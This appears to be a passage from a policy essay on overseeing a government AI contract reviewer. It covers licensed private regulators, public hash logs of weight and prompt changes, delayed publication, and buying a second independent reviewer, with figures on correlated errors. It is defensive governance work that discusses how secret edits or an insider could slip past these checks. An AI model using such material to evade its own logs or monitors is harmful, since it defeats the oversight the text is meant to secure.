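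Ball, whose own scheme is voluntary, argues for regulating companies rather than individual models because developers change model weights almost weekly, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. This makes sense for a general chatbot, but the contract reviewer would change rarely enough for a regulator to certify each version.

The main objection is that companies will prefer lenient regulators. Hadfield and Clark reply that governments would measure each regulator's results and refuse or withdraw its licence if it fell short. This would work for fraud in card payments, where banks learn about most losses within weeks. It would work less well for a contract reviewer, since nobody knows how many overpriced contracts it missed until someone examines them. It would hardly work at all for disasters that may happen once in decades.

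The Gujarat results are a reason to assign companies to licensed regulators at random. That would remove the reward for leniency, but also much of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators inventive. A government could keep some of that competition by giving the regulators with the best measured results more companies to oversee. It would then have to protect the office that measures the results, because a minister could otherwise change the scores to favour a lenient regulator.

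### Public logs of changes

Auditors and regulators need a reliable record of changes to an AI system. Web browsers already depend on similar records for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that don't appear in public logs. Each log's software calculates a hash of all the entries, so anyone who kept yesterday's hash can tell if someone has altered an older entry.

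The Reviewer Board could keep a log like this for the contract reviewer's weights, system prompt, raters' guidelines and price data. If the servers loaded only what was in the log, just as Chrome accepts only logged certificates, an official could not make a secret edit by skipping the log. Someone outside the board would still need to check the servers.

Publishing everything immediately would help dishonest suppliers. If they learned that the reviewer flags prices more than 20% above the average, they could bid 19% above it. The board could instead publish the hash, the date and the approvers' names right away, give the full text to the administrative court, and release it publicly six months later. Readers could then use the hash to confirm that the released text was the one the board had approved.

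A hash doesn't show how new weights behave, so each entry for new weights should include test results. These could include how many of the same 1,000 old contracts the previous and new versions would each suspend.

### Several independent suppliers

Buying a second contract reviewer from another developer, in line with Forethought's advice, would make secret changes harder, because an insider at one developer could alter only one of the two systems. Both could read every contract separately, and a sudden rise in disagreements would give the board reason to investigate.

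The usual objection is that AI models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

In its first year, the contract reviewer caught 150 unlawful contracts, missed an estimated 50 and suspended 450 lawful ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates would catch about 37 of the 50 missed contracts if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but only 20 if it repeated 60% of the first one's mistakes.

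A second reviewer would also add false alarms. With the same 60% overlap, the two systems together would suspend 800 contracts, 630 lawful and 170 unlawful. The five judges can decide only 600 cases a year, so 200 suspensions would lapse without a ruling. The board could avoid this by letting only the first reviewer suspend contracts and sending the second's extra findings to auditors, who could check them after payment and recover any overcharge.

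Suppliers with different names may also have financial ties. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. A government that bought one reviewer from Anthropic and another from Google would be buying from a company and one of its largest investors. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold stock without votes, so the tie doesn't give Google control of Claude. But if the two reviewers ran in the same company's data centres or used the same firm's raters, a single insider there might be able to influence both. Before signing, the board should ask each supplier for a list of its owners, cloud providers and rating companies, and choose the pair with the fewest in common.
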